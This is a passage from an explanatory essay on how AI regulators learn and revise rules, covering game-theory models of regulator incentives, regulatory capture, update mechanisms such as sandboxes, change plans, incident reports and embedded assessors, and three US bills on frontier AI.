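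The vigilant payment doesn't work perfectly either. If companies are always safe, a regulator does better without the tools, and in Bova and colleagues' simulations some regulators become complacent. The government also needs its own monitoring to discover what a regulator missed. Strong deterrence can also stop companies from taking worthwhile risks. In the example Bova and colleagues analyse, a detection rate of about 60% gives the best balance. The Gujarat auditors earned more for accuracy, whether or not they found a violation, so their pay resembled the vigilant payment more than the bounty.

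### Users who judge the regulator

A public regulator may also need an incentive to enforce the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this with three populations. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Members of each population copy peers with higher payoffs. In one example, making the system safe lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5, enforcing the rules lowers a regulator's payoff by 0.5, and being punished by a regulator lowers a developer's payoff by 1.5.

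In the basic version, regulators receive funding whenever people use AI, whether or not they enforce anything. They therefore gain nothing from enforcement, however heavy the penalty for developers, so regulators stop enforcing and developers stop trying to make their systems safe. Users keep using AI if an unsafe system is still better than none, and otherwise stop.

The second version rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers. After paying for the punishment itself, a regulator gains 1.5 from each catch. If everyone uses AI and a share s of developers are unsafe, the average gain from enforcing is

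1.5s − 0.5

which is positive only when more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers, meanwhile, benefit from safety only when more than a third of regulators enforce. From some starting points, this produces a cycle like the one among the lenders. Enforcement makes developers safe, regulators then stop enforcing because there is little to catch, and unsafe development returns.

In the third version, users adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses funding worth 4, so enforcement is worthwhile even if every developer is already safe. But if enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, it costs more than the funding it protects, and the arrangement breaks down. Users can then be worse off than before if even unsafe AI would have been useful to them.

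These results depend on users knowing, without effort, which regulators do a good job. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as checking less often, rather than as all or nothing. It finds that easy checking is important, because companies can otherwise shift more of the risk onto users. Many people also can't refuse to use a system. For example, a loan applicant may have to accept whatever software the bank uses. Most countries also don't have several AI regulators competing for a good reputation.

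Alalawi and colleagues suggest some practical steps that don't depend on the details of the model. A public register could show which evaluation belongs to which version of an AI system. Regulators could also publish their tests in advance and explain any later changes, which would make it harder to hide an inconvenient result.

### What to keep fixed and how often to revise

A regulator needs to keep its aim fixed while it changes the means. For hiring software, the aim might be that equally qualified applicants have the same chance of an interview, whatever their sex or ethnic group. The regulator can then change the audit method and the definition of hiring software as employers find ways round them. If it can change the aim just as easily, it can present a failure as a success by measuring something else.

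Lawmakers have to agree on a fixed aim in advance, and companies will learn to satisfy whatever measure represents it. The regulator could keep a second measure that carries no penalties. For example, it could send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the audit results improve but the test results don't, the audits have probably stopped working.

Deciding how often to revise a rule is harder. A regulator that changes its rules every year will collect data on companies still adjusting to the last change, much like a lender that retrains its model too often. If the regulator in the inspection example had kept each rate for four years, the last three years of each period would have shown the rate's real effect. But it would have had to accept three years of violations to learn that 5% was too low. Trying 20% in half the country and 5% in the other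 half would have given the answer in two years.

The regulator would need a faster process for emergencies. A law could let it restrict a product immediately but end the restriction after, say, 12 months unless the regulator has published evidence for keeping it. Companies could then challenge a mistake without waiting for a new law, although a weak regulator might let useful restrictions expire.

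### Appeals and capture

Appeals correct individual mistakes and can also help the regulator find where a system goes wrong, but people who appeal aren't typical of everyone affected. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to refuse 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal and 20 of them win. The error rate could be 2% if everyone with a good case appealed, or far higher if most of them gave up. Rechecking a random 200 of the other refusals would give a much better estimate, though it would take staff time and probably uncover mistakes that the office would then have to correct.

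Companies can also take part in revising the rules more easily than the people their systems affect. A bank can pay a lawyer to answer every consultation, while an applicant it rejected seldom knows a consultation is happening. A regulator can pay community groups to take part, or interview a random sample of applicants. Both options cost money and slow the process.

A regulator can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise. AI regulators are especially exposed because they need the same experts and computing power as the companies and usually can't pay as much. Staff may avoid offending a future employer. Waiting periods before they can join a company reduce this problem but make it harder to recruit people with up-to-date knowledge. The regulator may also depend on companies to explain their own technology. Publishing inspection data lets outsiders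 notice when enforcement weakens, although companies will object that some of the data are confidential. Gujarat's rule on changing auditors suggests that rotation achieves little if the company still chooses and pays the replacement.

### Ways of updating the rules

Several working mechanisms already have some of these features. The most direct is a power to change a number in the law. Article 51 of the AI Act (*AI Act Documents*) requires the European Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold as technology develops. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without a full new law, though the Parliament or the Council can object. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April 2026. Experts and national governments had urged it to act, and tens of models seemed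 likely to pass the 2023 threshold within months.

Giving a regulator the power to revise its rules therefore doesn't guarantee that it will. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compared four prominent AI frameworks and found that none specified what information should lead to a change. They see advantages in this, because nobody can list every development in advance. But leaving this unspecified also makes delay easy. A law could leave the decision open but require the regulator to review the threshold each year and publish its reasons for keeping it. Rules that are easy to change are also easy to abolish. In January 2025, for example, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI.

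A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under the regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from certain rules. The AI Act provides for national sandboxes, and the EU's AI Office is due to set up its own from 2028. Sandboxes can give officials detailed knowledge of a product before it reaches the public, but only from companies that volunteer. Research for the Bank for International Settlements by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies in Britain's sandbox for financial technology raised about 15% more capital after they entered. This doesn't show that customers were safer or that the regulator wrote better rules.

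The US Food and Drug Administration uses pre-approved change plans for medical AI. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the manufacturer could retrain software that reads X-rays on images from a new type of scanner, as long as accuracy stayed above an agreed level. The plan lets the manufacturer adjust how the device meets a fixed aim, but it covers only changes that someone foresaw.

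Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody foresaw, and both the AI Act and California's SB 53 require them. But the number of reports can be misleading. If incidents fall from 100 to 80 while the share that companies report rises from 20% to 50%, reports will double from 20 to 40. Punishing every company that reports an incident would discourage reporting. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration waives some penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

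The newest mechanism is to place outside assessors inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

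Assessors working inside a company can see problems that the company wouldn't put in a report. But unlike bank examiners, who work for the government and have legal powers, these assessors are there because the companies invited them. These arrangements are too new for anyone to know whether they change what the companies do.

| Mechanism | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power to amend a threshold | Little by itself | The regulator can put off using it |
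| Sandbox | How a product works before full release | Only volunteers take part |
| Change plan | Whether planned updates meet an agreed standard | Misses unforeseen changes |
| Incident reports | Harms that nobody expected | Companies decide what to report |
| Embedded assessors | Problems inside a company | Depend on the company's consent |

These mechanisms can help a regulator notice problems, but they are much less useful for showing whether a rule has worked, because none of them includes a comparison group.

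### Learning and blocking in three American proposals

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

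Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act relies most on blocking, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Blocking gives the best protection against irreversible harm. But a regulator that refuses a model may never learn whether the model would have been safe, just as a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Approving a model for a small number of users first would provide some of the missing evidence.

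The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would gather more information during development by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators wouldn't need an invitation, unlike the assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability gives developers a reason to look for faults, but it may also make them reluctant to write down what they find. Under the draft, the government could limit how fast capabilities grow, which would give evaluators more time, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

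Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would have fewer fixed requirements to game, but the regulator would also have fewer to enforce before a model became dangerous enough to block.

All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Differences between states could help researchers compare rules, although a developer that releases the same model nationwide may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

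### Acting before the evidence is complete

Harm may become entrenched while a regulator collects evidence. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should sometimes act on partial information, such as interim results from people trying to make a model misbehave. They compare this to closing a border in a pandemic, which is most useful early on, before anyone knows how dangerous the disease is.

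The argument depends on how costs grow. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 a month, while the harm it prevents starts at 1 a month and doubles every month.

| Time | Total cost of the safeguard | Total harm without it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60 | 63 |
| 12 months | 120 | 4,095 |

Over a year, the safeguard is worth its cost even if the danger has only a 3% chance of being real. If the harm stayed at 1 a month, it would total 12, and the safeguard wouldn't be worth its cost even if the danger were certain. Kolt and colleagues therefore want regulators to consider how closely an AI system is connected to others, because a fault in software that controls a power grid can spread in ways a fault in a photo editor can't.

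Critics say such precaution sacrifices the benefits of new technology. Kolt and colleagues reply that the losses from early action often grow linearly, as in the table. But benefits can also compound. If an AI system speeds up medical research, a year's delay could hold back every discovery that would have built on its results. A regulator would have to estimate how both harms and benefits would grow, usually with poor data. The case for early action is strongest when the regulator can reverse its decision and the harm would be permanent.

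### Predictable rules and gaming the revisions

Companies reasonably complain about rules that keep changing. A hospital that spends two years installing an AI system needs some assurance that the system will still be legal when it is ready. Bertuzzi describes the delay over the EU's threshold as partly a conflict between adaptability and legal predictability. A regulator can reduce this conflict by announcing review dates in advance and giving existing products time to adjust. But a regulator that guarantees five years without changes can't change the rules in response to a danger it discovers in the second year.

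Predictable revisions are also easier to game. Suppose a regulator sets next year's maximum error rate at whatever a company achieves this year. A company that could cheaply reduce its error rate to 2% may stop at 5% to avoid a stricter limit. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Companies can also behave unusually well during a trial that will determine future rules, or exaggerate their costs when the regulator asks about them.

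Unannounced inspections make it harder for a company to behave better during a trial than it normally does. Keeping the limit fixed for several years lets companies benefit from improving. The regulator can also base each company's limit on what its competitors achieve, so that no company can loosen its own limit by performing badly. This works best with many similar companies. If there are only a few developers of advanced models, they might all find it worthwhile to perform worse than they could.
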